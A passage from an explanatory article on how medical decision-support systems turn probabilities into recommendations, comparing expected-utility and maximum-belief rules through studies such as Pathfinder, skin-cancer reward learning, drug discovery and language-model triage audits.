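A second evaluation, in Heckerman's 1991 book, compared two versions of the program, Pathfinder III and Pathfinder IV, on 53 referred cases. Both used the expected-utility rule with the same utilities, so the results are not evidence about the rules. Pathfinder III treated all findings as independent given the disease, while Pathfinder IV represented many of the connections between them.

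| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the standard diagnosis, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Expert's average rating of the probabilities, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |

The gain of 324 micromorts came entirely from better probabilities. Heckerman valued this gain at about $6,000 per patient, using the expert's later price of $20 per micromort. The better version took about 40 extra hours to build, so at $400 an hour the work would pay for itself after three cases.

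The money calculation is less reliable than it looks. The difference in average loss had a significance level of 0.08, because both versions had no loss in most cases and large losses in a few. Pathfinder III's average and standard deviation imply that a single case accounted for almost half of its total loss, or more. Without that case, the saving would have been much smaller.

Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which the expert rated Pathfinder IV much higher. In eight of them, representing the connections between findings had helped. In five of those eight, it helped indirectly, because the expert gave better probabilities when he could consider one feature in light of another. Heckerman also found three cases in which the new version did much worse.

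One improvement came from dividing a disease into types. One type of necrotizing lymphadenitis always shows dead tissue and may show many plasma cells, a kind of immune cell. The other type may lack dead tissue but never shows many plasma cells. A lymph node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore can't have either type. A program that lists the disease only once and assumes that these two features occur independently within it would wrongly keep it as a possibility. Dividing a disease into types can therefore improve the probabilities even when the types have the same treatment.

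As in 1988, the standard came from the expert's reading of the findings. Heckerman did not use the patient's actual disease because, in a separate study, mistakes by the non-expert who identified the features completely hid the difference between the two versions. A hospital might therefore see little benefit from better probabilities or a better rule until the people entering the findings make fewer mistakes.

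### Skin cancer: the same network with different values

More recent systems learn from images instead of an expert's probabilities. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of bringing values into such a system. They trained a neural network on 10,015 magnified images of skin lesions to recognise seven conditions: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and four benign ones. On 1,511 new images, the network gave melanoma the highest score in only 61.4% of melanoma cases.

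Three dermatologists then wrote a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true condition and diagnosis, equivalent to a table of U(i,j). A second program used reinforcement learning to choose a diagnosis from the network's output. It tried diagnoses on the training images, received the reward or penalty for each, and learned which choices earned the most reward.

| Errors | Top-scoring condition | Reward-trained program |
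|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, out of 171 | 66 | 35 |
| Basal cell carcinomas missed, out of 93 | 19 | 12 |
| Errors on the other five conditions, out of 1,247 images | 213 | 286 |
| All errors, out of 1,511 images | 298 | 333 |

The counts for each condition are calculated from the published percentages and totals. The program found 79.5% of melanomas, up from 61.4%, and 87.1% of basal cell carcinomas, up from about 79.6%. It identified 38 more cancers but made 73 more errors on the other conditions. Some of those errors, such as confusing two harmless growths, may matter little, but others could lead to needless surgery or leave a precancerous lesion untreated.

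The share of all images diagnosed correctly fell from 80.3% to 78.0%. But Barata and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%, evidently because their average gives each condition equal weight. The program with fewer total errors missed more melanomas.

This first comparison changed the training as well as the values. A cleaner comparison used the same network and changed only how it turned scores into decisions. Ten specialists each stated how probable cancer had to be before they would cut out a lesion. The precancerous condition counted as malignant here. With a threshold of 50%, the system would have removed 78.2% of malignant lesions. With the specialists' thresholds, it would have removed 88.9% on average, about the same as the 88.0% for programs trained on the specialists' rewards.

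The network's scores were the same under every threshold, so this gain came from the rule and the values it was based on. But lowering a threshold on the same scores never reduces the number of benign lesions removed and usually increases it.

Barata and colleagues then added local treatment as an option, which is best for the precancerous condition. Acting on the top-scoring condition led to the wrong management for 21.8% of the 307 malignant lesions. The reward-trained program reduced this to 13.4%, while thresholds on the original network reduced it to 5.2%. A builder could therefore improve this measure more without retraining the network, but the measure does not count unnecessary treatment of benign lesions.

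### When thresholds were not enough

The reward-trained program did better in a third test, on 524 high-risk patients with many moles. They had 7,375 lesions, of which 55 were very early melanomas. The system could recommend dismissing, monitoring or removing each lesion.

| Method | Melanomas removed, out of 55 | Patients losing more than three benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the top-scoring condition | 5 | 2 |
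| Specialists' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Specialists' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained program | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained program would also have monitored 11 of the other melanomas, and the specialists considered monitoring acceptable for such slow-growing cancers. But it would have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, nearly six per patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many appointments a clinic can offer and how patients feel about being monitored for cancer.

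This advantage came only partly from the rewards. Barata and colleagues trained and tested this version on lesions from the same group of patients, each time testing it on a part of the data left out of training. This version also compared each lesion with the patient's others, as a dermatologist would. The threshold method used scores from a network trained on a different collection of images. A fairer test of the rule would give both methods the same training data and patient information.

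The study's comparison of the two rules is also inexact because the original network's scores were not posterior probabilities for the patients it had learned from. Its training gave extra weight to rare conditions, so choosing the top-scoring condition applied the maximum-belief rule to scores that already favored them. The network still missed 39% of melanomas, which supports the earlier point that rarity is a poor substitute for severity.

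Barata and colleagues also asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images and choose a treatment, first alone and then with the output of one of the two programs.

| Dermatologists' results | Alone | With the original network | With the reward-trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best treatment chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

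These results are encouraging because a doctor normally makes the final decision. However, one in five images in this part of the study was a melanoma, compared with about one in nine in the full test set and far fewer among the high-risk patients. A program that leans towards melanoma looks better when melanomas are common, so the gain in correct diagnoses would probably be smaller in a clinic.

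The dermatologists saw both programs' outputs as probabilities, but rewards had influenced the second program's outputs. A doctor who lowers the threshold for surgery because melanoma is dangerous might therefore account for the danger twice. Barata and colleagues suggest that the second program helped because it was less overconfident, which is also plausible. A team could test this by showing doctors the original network's recalibrated probabilities with a separate recommendation based on the rewards.

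The values in all these tests came from dermatologists. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that they left out patients' preferences. They hope that doctors and patients will write such tables together.

### Separating the rule from the probabilities

The drug-discovery experiment by Dyrland and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its recalibration method, lets us measure the two effects separately. Its cases were 3,588 molecules, 326 of them active against a particular protein, so it provides evidence about the method but not about patients.

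Dyrland and colleagues compared each program's usual method with the expected-utility rule applied to recalibrated probabilities. In one of their four sets of utilities, correctly identifying an active molecule has a utility of 10, missing one has −10, correctly dismissing an inactive one has 1, and a false alarm has 0.

Their results for equal utilities show which molecules the maximum-belief rule would select using recalibrated probabilities, because the two rules agree when both errors are equally bad. The middle column below shows how those same choices score with the unequal utilities.

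| Average utility per molecule | Usual method | Recalibrated, maximum belief | Recalibrated, expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Neural network | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.64 |

Recalibration accounted for nearly two-thirds of the random forest's gain, and the rule accounted for the rest. The neural network's whole gain came from the rule. Recalibration alone worsened the network's results because it then classified fewer molecules as active, and missing an active molecule is a serious error.

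Recalibration alone increased the neural network's missed active molecules from 49 to 65, but it reduced false alarms from 97 to 73 and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 96.2%. The expected-utility rule then lowered accuracy to 89.1%, but this version was the most useful by these utilities.

Dyrland and colleagues tried 10,000 sets of utilities and rescaled the results from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). The combined method made little difference for a typical set of utilities, with the median result rising from 0.967 to 0.974 for the random forest and from 0.959 to 0.961 for the neural network. But the method made a large difference for some other sets, and the worst result rose from 0.76 to 0.96 for the random forest and from 0.85 to 0.92 for the neural network. Medical utilities are not a random sample of all possible utilities, so a builder should look at the results for the losses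 that patients actually face.

Dyrland and colleagues also applied the expected-utility rule to the programs' original scores, without recalibration. This generally improved on the usual method and sometimes beat the recalibrated version, but did worse than the recalibrated version on average over all the utilities. A team without data for recalibration may still gain from the rule, though less reliably.

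A further test changed the share of active molecules from 9% to about 67%. The median result of the usual method fell to 0.834 for the random forest and 0.893 for the neural network. Adjusting the probabilities for the new share and applying the expected-utility rule raised the medians to 0.967 and 0.941. The adjustment plausibly explains most of this recovery, since the rule alone had made little difference to the medians before. The adjustment required knowing the new share, which a clinic may have to estimate.

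Dyrland and colleagues regard these experiments as a check on their calculations, because decision theory already guarantees that choices based on utility do at least as well as others. But the guarantee depends on having the right probabilities and judging the results by the right utilities.

### How overconfidence can remove the gain

Wrong probabilities can easily cancel the benefit, as Jakaite and Schetinin show. In their osteoarthritis example, the lower threshold helped only the patients with a 40% chance of disease. If an overconfident system gave these patients a probability of 23%, which is below both thresholds, they would go untreated under either rule and the gain would disappear. A team comparing the rules on such a system would find no difference and might conclude that utilities don't matter. Singh and colleagues warn that a threshold based on costs can't guarantee a particular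 error rate when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

A comparison that uses the same utilities for every patient can also miss a benefit that varies from patient to patient. *Personalized Prognosis & Treatment Using Lusted-Jaynes Machines* (Porta Mana, Rye and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom will develop Alzheimer's disease. The system learns probabilities from clinical data and lets the doctor enter the benefits and harms of each treatment for the individual patient.

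Two fictional patients, Olivia and Bianca, have the same test results and the same probability of developing Alzheimer's disease. Bianca also has allergies and other conditions that make some treatments riskier for her, so her best treatment is different from Olivia's. Under the maximum-belief rule, both women would get the same prediction, and the doctor would have to account for the difference.

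## Last step: test which rule a finished system follows

A team can agree on the hypotheses, the probabilities and the utilities and still build a system that names the most probable disease every time. A hospital that buys a system may not know its rule at all. An auditor can usually work out the rule from outside, by comparing the system's degrees of belief with its recommendations:

1. For each test case, record the system's degree of belief in every hypothesis and, separately, its recommendation.
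2. Count how often it recommends the disease with the highest degree of belief.
3. Change the stated losses, keep the findings the same, and check whether the recommendations move the right way.
4. Calculate the average loss of the recommendations under the utilities that the system is meant to follow.

### Comparing recommendations with beliefs

An auditor can log an ordinary program's probabilities before the program applies its rule, but has to ask a language model for them. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions. They asked for the recommendation in a separate conversation so that neither answer could influence the other.

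The auditor should ask for the system's confidence as a number, because a rating in words may carry almost no information. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed.

A system that follows the maximum-belief rule always recommends its top disease, and one that follows the expected-utility rule does the same when the diagnosis is nearly certain, as it was in most of Heckerman's Pathfinder cases. The auditor therefore needs cases in which the two rules should disagree. If the choice is between Hodgkin's disease and a viral infection, and missing Hodgkin's has a loss of 70 while wrongly diagnosing it has a loss of 5, the rules disagree for patients whose chance of Hodgkin's is between 6.7% and 50%. Thirty such patients are enough for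 a useful check, because a system that departed from its top disease in 10% of such cases would have only about a 4% chance of naming it in all 30.

When a system recommends something other than the disease it considers most likely, its choices across cases show what losses it is acting on. Suppose it recommends treatment for patients with a 12%, 20% or 35% chance of Hodgkin's disease, but not for those with a 3%, 5% or 8% chance. Its treatment threshold is between 8% and 12%, so it acts as if missing a case were between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Real decisions rarely split this cleanly at one probability, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find the ratio that best reproduced each system's choices.

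Sometimes no ratio fits a system's choices, as when it treats a patient to whom it gives a 5% chance of having the disease but dismisses one to whom it gives a 30% chance. The system may be acting on beliefs other than the ones it reported, or it may be following neither rule.

### Changing the losses

A system that starts recommending treatment at exactly 50% could be following the maximum-belief rule or the expected-utility rule with equal losses. These always give the same recommendation, so testing more cases won't tell them apart, and the auditor has to change the losses. The table shows what should happen for a patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 90% chance of a viral infection.

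| Stated losses (missed case, needless treatment) | Threshold | Maximum-belief rule | Expected-utility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 5 | 16.7% | Viral | Viral |
| 70 and 5 | 6.7% | Viral | Hodgkin's |
| 700 and 50 | 6.7% | Viral | Hodgkin's |
| 70 and 140 | 66.7% | Viral | Viral |

The third row multiplies both losses by ten, which shouldn't change the recommendation. This helps detect a language model that reacts to large numbers. The auditor should also reword the losses, and should ask for the probability again after showing them to the system. The probability should stay the same, because the patient's chance of cancer doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss it.

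Many commercial systems don't let users enter losses. The auditor can then ask the manufacturer to rerun the cases with a different loss table. If the manufacturer refuses, the best available evidence is the ratio implied by the system's choices. A ratio close to 1 doesn't show which rule the system follows.

### What accuracy and the area under the ROC curve reward

The last part of the audit is to score the recommendations, but the wrong system can score higher on the usual measures. This can be seen with the three cut-offs from the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 of whom have Hodgkin's disease. The table adds the accuracy of each cut-off and two policies that need no system.

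| Policy | Cases missed | Needless treatments | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 7,000 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 94% | 2,900 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.2 | 10 | 200 | 79% | 1,700 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.1 | 5 | 450 | 54.5% | 2,600 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 900 | 10% | 4,500 |

The cut-off of 0.5 is the most accurate policy, followed by treating nobody. The cut-off of 0.2 has the lowest total loss but is 15 percentage points less accurate than the cut-off of 0.5. Because all errors count equally in accuracy, a hospital that uses it to choose between systems favours systems that follow the maximum-belief rule.

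In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider and colleagues work out which losses other common scores imply. The Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold from 0% to 100%, including thresholds no doctor would use. The logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what turns out to be true, gives the most weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. At those extremes one kind of error hardly matters, and treating everybody or nobody would do nearly as well. The expected calibration error doesn't correspond to any mixture of thresholds, so a system can improve on it while its recommendations get worse. Schneider and colleagues propose averaging the loss over the thresholds users are likely to need.

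Another popular measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, often called the AUC. The curve plots the share of patients with the disease who are flagged against the share of patients without it who are flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An area of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

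The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about the threshold in use. A system that gives every patient with Hodgkin's disease a probability of 4% and everyone else 2% has a perfect AUC of 1, but with a threshold of 6.7% it would send every cancer patient home. Flores and colleagues explain that the AUC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the system would perform, which may be much better than how the system a hospital has bought performs. The AUC is still worth calculating, because a low value means that no threshold will make the system perform well.

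### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit scores the decisions themselves. If t is the decision threshold and n the number of patients, it is

(true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t/(1 − t)

A true positive is a patient with the disease whom the system recommends treating. The factor t/(1 − t) is the loss from a needless treatment divided by the loss from a missed case. With losses of 5 and 70, the factor is 1/14.

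A cut-off of 0.2 finds 90 of the 100 cases and treats 200 patients needlessly, so its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.200/14 = 0.076. This is as good as finding 7.6 cases in every 100 patients without treating anyone needlessly. The net benefit is 0.059 for a cut-off of 0.5, 0.063 for a cut-off of 0.1, 0.036 for treating everybody and zero for treating nobody. Net benefit ranks the policies in the same order as total loss, because 70 times the net benefit is the loss per patient that a policy saves compared with treating nobody. For the cut-off of 0.2, this saving is 70 × 0.0757 = 5.3, and the total loss falls from 7,000 to 1,700.

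A decision curve plots a system's net benefit at every threshold, so readers who disagree about the losses can each look at the threshold that fits their own view. The usual method sets the cut-off equal to the threshold, as a doctor would if they took the scores to be probabilities. The graph also has lines showing the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody, and a system is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both. Three points on the hospital's curve show how to read it.

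| Threshold | Treat everybody | Cut-off equal to the threshold | Best of the three cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.068 (cut-off 0.2) |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.040 | 0.055 (cut-off 0.5) |
| 50% | −0.800 | 0.040 | 0.040 (cut-off 0.5) |

The system is better than both simple policies at all three thresholds. But at 10% and 20% it would do better with a higher cut-off, because its low scores overestimate the risk of disease. Of the 255 patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.2, only five (about 2%) have Hodgkin's disease. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard and colleagues suggest drawing a second curve showing the best net benefit any cut-off can reach. The gap between the two curves shows how much net benefit recalibration could add. An auditor who finds a large gap should correct the probabilities before concluding that the rule is at fault.

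### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed cost curves for the same purpose. The horizontal axis is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative, which equals the decision threshold. The vertical axis is the average loss, so lower is better. In the version Millard and colleagues discuss, the two losses always sum to 2.

At a threshold of 10%, a missed case then counts as a loss of 1.8 and a needless treatment as a loss of 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.1, the hospital's system misses the disease in 0.5% of all patients and treats 45% needlessly, for an average loss of 0.005 × 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.099. With a cut-off of 0.2, the average loss falls to 0.058. Plotting the average loss against the threshold, with the cut-off always equal to the threshold, gives a Brier curve, so called because the area under it is the Brier score. Plotting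 it with the best cut-off at each threshold shows what the system could achieve with perfect calibration.

Millard and colleagues show that decision curves and Brier curves always favour the same system at any one threshold. The reason is visible in the formulas, since the loss on a Brier curve equals

2(1 − t) × (share of patients with the disease − net benefit)

At a fixed t, a higher net benefit always means a lower loss. But the factor 1 − t changes along the curve, so averaging over thresholds can rank two systems differently depending on which curve the auditor uses. If two systems' curves cross, it is safer to find out which thresholds the hospital's patients have than to compare areas.

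### When the disease is rarer at the next site

A system's results also depend on how common the disease is. Flores and colleagues describe a way to estimate results at a new site from old test cases by giving more weight to whichever group is more common there. Like the earlier method for adjusting probabilities, it assumes that only the frequency of the disease differs between the sites.

In the earlier example, 1% of the clinic's patients have Hodgkin's disease, compared with 10% of the hospital's, so each sick patient in the test counts as 0.1 of a patient and each healthy one as 1.1.

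| Policy, per 1,000 clinic patients | Cases missed | Needless treatments | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 10 | 0 | 700 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.5 | 4 | 22 | 390 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.2 | 1 | 220 | 1,170 |
| Treat if the score is above 0.1 | 0.5 | 495 | 2,510 |

The cut-off of 0.2 was best in the hospital, but at the clinic it is worse than treating nobody. An auditor who saw only the clinic's results might conclude that the builder had chosen bad utilities, when the builder had only failed to adjust for the disease being rarer there. Accuracy is also misleading, because with a cut-off of 0.5 it rises from 94% to 97.4% although the system hasn't changed.

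Often nobody knows the new frequency exactly, so Flores and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values and average the net benefit over that range. They spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. For a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000 and half above.

Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of death in intensive care. The predictions had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients. But the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, a difference that AUC doesn't measure. They caution that the public dataset they used has too few African American patients to support a general conclusion.

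### Do language models respond to stated losses?

Language models are the hardest systems to audit because no line of code contains their rule. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three wordings.

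The main check was to raise the penalty for a missed case from 2 to 20, which should push a model towards "high", and separately to raise the penalty for a false alarm by the same amount, which should push it towards "low". A model that reacts only to the size of the penalty will move the same way both times.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, and only those two put the ratios clearly in the right order. They were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording. Both models failed when Liu and colleagues reworded the sentence, and the two smaller models failed with every wording. With one of the new wordings, Qwen moved towards "low" when missed cases became more harmful.

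The models seemed to have the information they needed but seldom combined it correctly. Liu and colleagues could read each patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as well as conventional programs predict it, with an AUC of about 0.83. They could also read which error the prompt had described as worse, although in the early layers this partly reflects the different words in the prompts. This evidence is correlational, since nobody altered the internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

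Without stated losses, all four models tended to answer "high". They flagged between 88% and 98% of the women who developed diabetes and between 51% and 72% of those who didn't. A hospital that used one of them without stating losses would be accepting that trade-off.

These models are older and small by current standards, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,248 versions of written emergency cases. They stated seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each with the ratio implied by the model's decisions.

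The results were much better. When they could reason first, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes. When the prompt stated no ratio, the models' implied ratios differed widely and changed with the amount of reasoning, so an auditor has to test the exact settings the hospital will use.

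Asking a model which losses it uses is a poor substitute for this test. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 diagnose cases from four areas of medicine, with the option to defer. The losses the models reported in general terms predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while losses inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%.

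In the same experiment, the models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if deferring now carried a larger loss. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that fitted a single set of losses rose from 75% to at least 99%. Showing a model its own probability can therefore change the behaviour under test, so auditors have another reason to record beliefs and recommendations separately.

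### Training models to act on their own beliefs

Hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers may be limited to small models. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to teach such models the expected-utility rule directly. They used six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and 200 cases from 20 datasets in medicine, finance, education and other fields.

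In one case, a student has passed none of their courses. The loss is 100 for offering support to a student who would have stayed anyway, and 1,000 for failing to support one who then drops out. The threshold for recommending support is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, so a model that estimates a 30% chance of dropping out should recommend it. None of the prompts included the threshold, and each problem appeared in eight versions, for example as a bet, an insurance policy or a simple ratio of losses.

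Before training, the models made two kinds of error. When they had to answer briefly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. The models also changed their probabilities once the losses appeared, although the evidence was the same.

Each training example paired a probability the model had given earlier with the action that the expected-utility rule recommends for that probability. Some models learned to give short answers and others to write out the calculation. In another set of examples, the prompt left out one or both losses, and the model had to say what was missing instead of deciding. The table gives the range of results across the six models for short answers.

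| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in probability when losses appear, beyond random variation | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Correctly recognised which losses, if any, were missing | 11% to 43% | 85% to 99.7% |
| Whole answer correct, including the decision | At most 30% | 78% to 94% |

Dividing the work between two trained models did better still. The first model checked whether the prompt stated both losses. If it did, the second wrote out the calculation and decided. This pair got 88% to 99% of answers right for five of the six base models. For the smallest Gemma model, it did slightly worse than a single trained model.

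The models applied the rule well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the losses. When training left out a whole type of presentation, models trained on short answers still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such problems than before training. A hospital that trains a model this way should therefore state the losses in a form the training covered.

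The training also can't correct the model's probabilities, because it used the model's own beliefs as the target. A model that gave every cancer patient a 2% chance of cancer could pass every test in the study and still send them all home. If the losses are given as numbers, the hospital can skip the training and have a separate program apply the rule. The training is more useful when people describe the consequences in their own words.

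### Why missed emergencies don't identify the rule

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month with 60 cases written by clinicians. They ran each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

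The service under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service never under-triaged in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. Its advice was too urgent in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it advised none of those patients to go to an emergency department.

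These errors are serious, but they don't show which rule produced them. A system could give the same wrong advice to a patient with severe asthma for at least three reasons, shown here with invented numbers.

| The system's probability of an emergency | How it decides | Threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Expected utility, with a missed emergency 10 times as bad as a needless visit | 9.1% | See a doctor in 24–48 hours |
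| 40% | Maximum belief | 50% | See a doctor in 24–48 hours |
| 60% | Expected utility, with a needless visit twice as bad as a missed emergency | 66.7% | See a doctor in 24–48 hours |

The system in the top row needs better medical judgement, the one in the middle row needs a different rule, and the one in the bottom row needs different utilities.

Recommending too little urgency for emergencies and too much for minor problems doesn't show which rule the service followed either. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service was biased towards the middle of the scale. But a system that correctly applied the expected-utility rule could also favour the middle when unsure, if its losses rose steeply with the number of levels by which it was wrong.

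Yamin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, to try to separate these explanations. Its probabilities ranked the cases well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. This suggests much of the problem was in how the model turned its beliefs into advice.

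A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because lowering it would normally have added false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than would have been possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so it may not have acted on any consistent set of losses. Yamin and colleagues couldn't test the service itself because that version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions.

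The format of the test also affects the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the standard versions of the four emergency cases to six other leading models. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt and 50% when the models answered a patient's message in their own words. In every free-text error, the model recommended seeing someone the same day, which the scoring counted as "24 to 48 hours". In a separate test on a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

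A model can therefore choose the wrong letter without holding a wrong belief. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) could tell from the internal activity of three small open models whether a case was an emergency, with an AUC of at least 0.95 in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. An auditor should use the format that patients will see, and should check by hand how the scoring sorts written answers into categories.

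OpenAI made a similar objection to the ChatGPT Health study. According to Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, the company said that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the service, and that OpenAI continuously updates the model.

Newer chatbots have under-triaged less often on other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. It also recognised all the warning signs most often, in 44 responses, compared with 39 for Gemini and 34 for Grok. The chatbots may therefore have differed in what they believed about the patients, but the counts would look much the same if ChatGPT-5.5 also had a lower threshold for sending people to hospital.
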